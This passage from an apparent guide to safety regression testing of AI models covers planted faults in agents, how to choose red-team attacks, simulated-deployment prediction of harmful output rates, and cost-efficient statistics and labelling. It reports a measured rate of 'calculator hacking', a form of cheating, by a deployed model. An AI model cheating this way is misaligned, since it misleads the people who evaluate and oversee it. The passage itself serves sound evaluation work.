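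In *AgentAssay*, Bhardwaj (2026) plants faults in an AI agent's prompt, tools, model or context and counts how many the tests detect. In one experiment, a method that compares the agent's patterns of behavior detected changes 86% of the time, while pass-or-fail results detected none. But a change in behavior isn't necessarily a loss of safety, so a detected change is mainly a reason to read the transcripts.

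Planted regressions can also show which attacks are worth keeping. Kaur points out that an attack that succeeds 90% of the time against both safe and unsafe models can't distinguish them. If it succeeds 90% of the time against unsafe models but 10% against safe ones, then for a harm with a rate of 0.1%, a single failed attack is as informative as about 4,400 ordinary prompts that don't produce the harm.

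A more realistic check is to compare predictions with what happens after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real ChatGPT conversations, had the new model write the next response, and scored the responses with fixed graders. After the model was released, they ran the same graders on its real use.

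When the real frequency of a kind of prohibited content changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether it rose or fell 92% of the time. OpenAI's tests built from prompts that had made earlier models misbehave were right 54% of the time, hardly better than guessing. This is a reason not to rely on an archive of old failures, although the study measured ordinary use, not determined attacks.

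The simulation also made large mistakes. It predicted 1.7 cases of "calculator hacking", a form of cheating, per 100,000 GPT-5.4 responses, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of that error to differences between the simulated and real environments. Such differences could also lead a red team that plants regressions in a simplified copy of its product to overestimate how many it would catch in the real one.

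### When the budget is small

The cost of this routine depends mostly on the target. Bhardwaj estimates that a complex agent costs $5 to $15 per run, so running each of 50 scenarios 100 times would cost $25,000 to $75,000. But Bhardwaj's own 7,605 trials cost $227, or about three cents each.

The easiest protection is to save every response and rescore it with a frozen judge, because that requires no new runs of the target. The next step should be to test the old and new models on the same fresh prompts. A team that can collect 1,000 responses could run both models on 500 prompts from several short runs of the generator. If the models' results differ on 4% of the prompts and both have a true rate of 5%, the team would have an 80% chance of ruling out a rise of about 2.2 percentage points. With separate prompts for each model, the smallest rise it could rule out with the same probability would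 be about 3.4 points.

A small core and the most serious past failures are also worth keeping. The team can postpone running reference models if the old model will remain available, and nightly tests matter less if the team controls the model's weights. Promptfoo's schedule, which replays prompts daily and regenerates them less often, can also save money if the daily job actually reuses the stored prompts.

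Sequential tests can save trials by stopping early. In Bhardwaj's experiments, one such test needed 78% fewer trials than a fixed-size test. The saving is usually largest when the models clearly differ, and a team that must rule out a small regression should expect to run most of its planned trials.

A team can also get by with fewer human labels by using the judge's verdicts to choose which responses people check, but people shouldn't check only the uncertain ones. Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, tested a common method that concentrates on cases where the judge is unsure. As the judge's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%, the method needed more labels, because it rarely checked the confident verdicts and had to allow for a large error in any of them. Even a team with only 100 labels should use some of them on responses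 that the judge confidently marked as safe.
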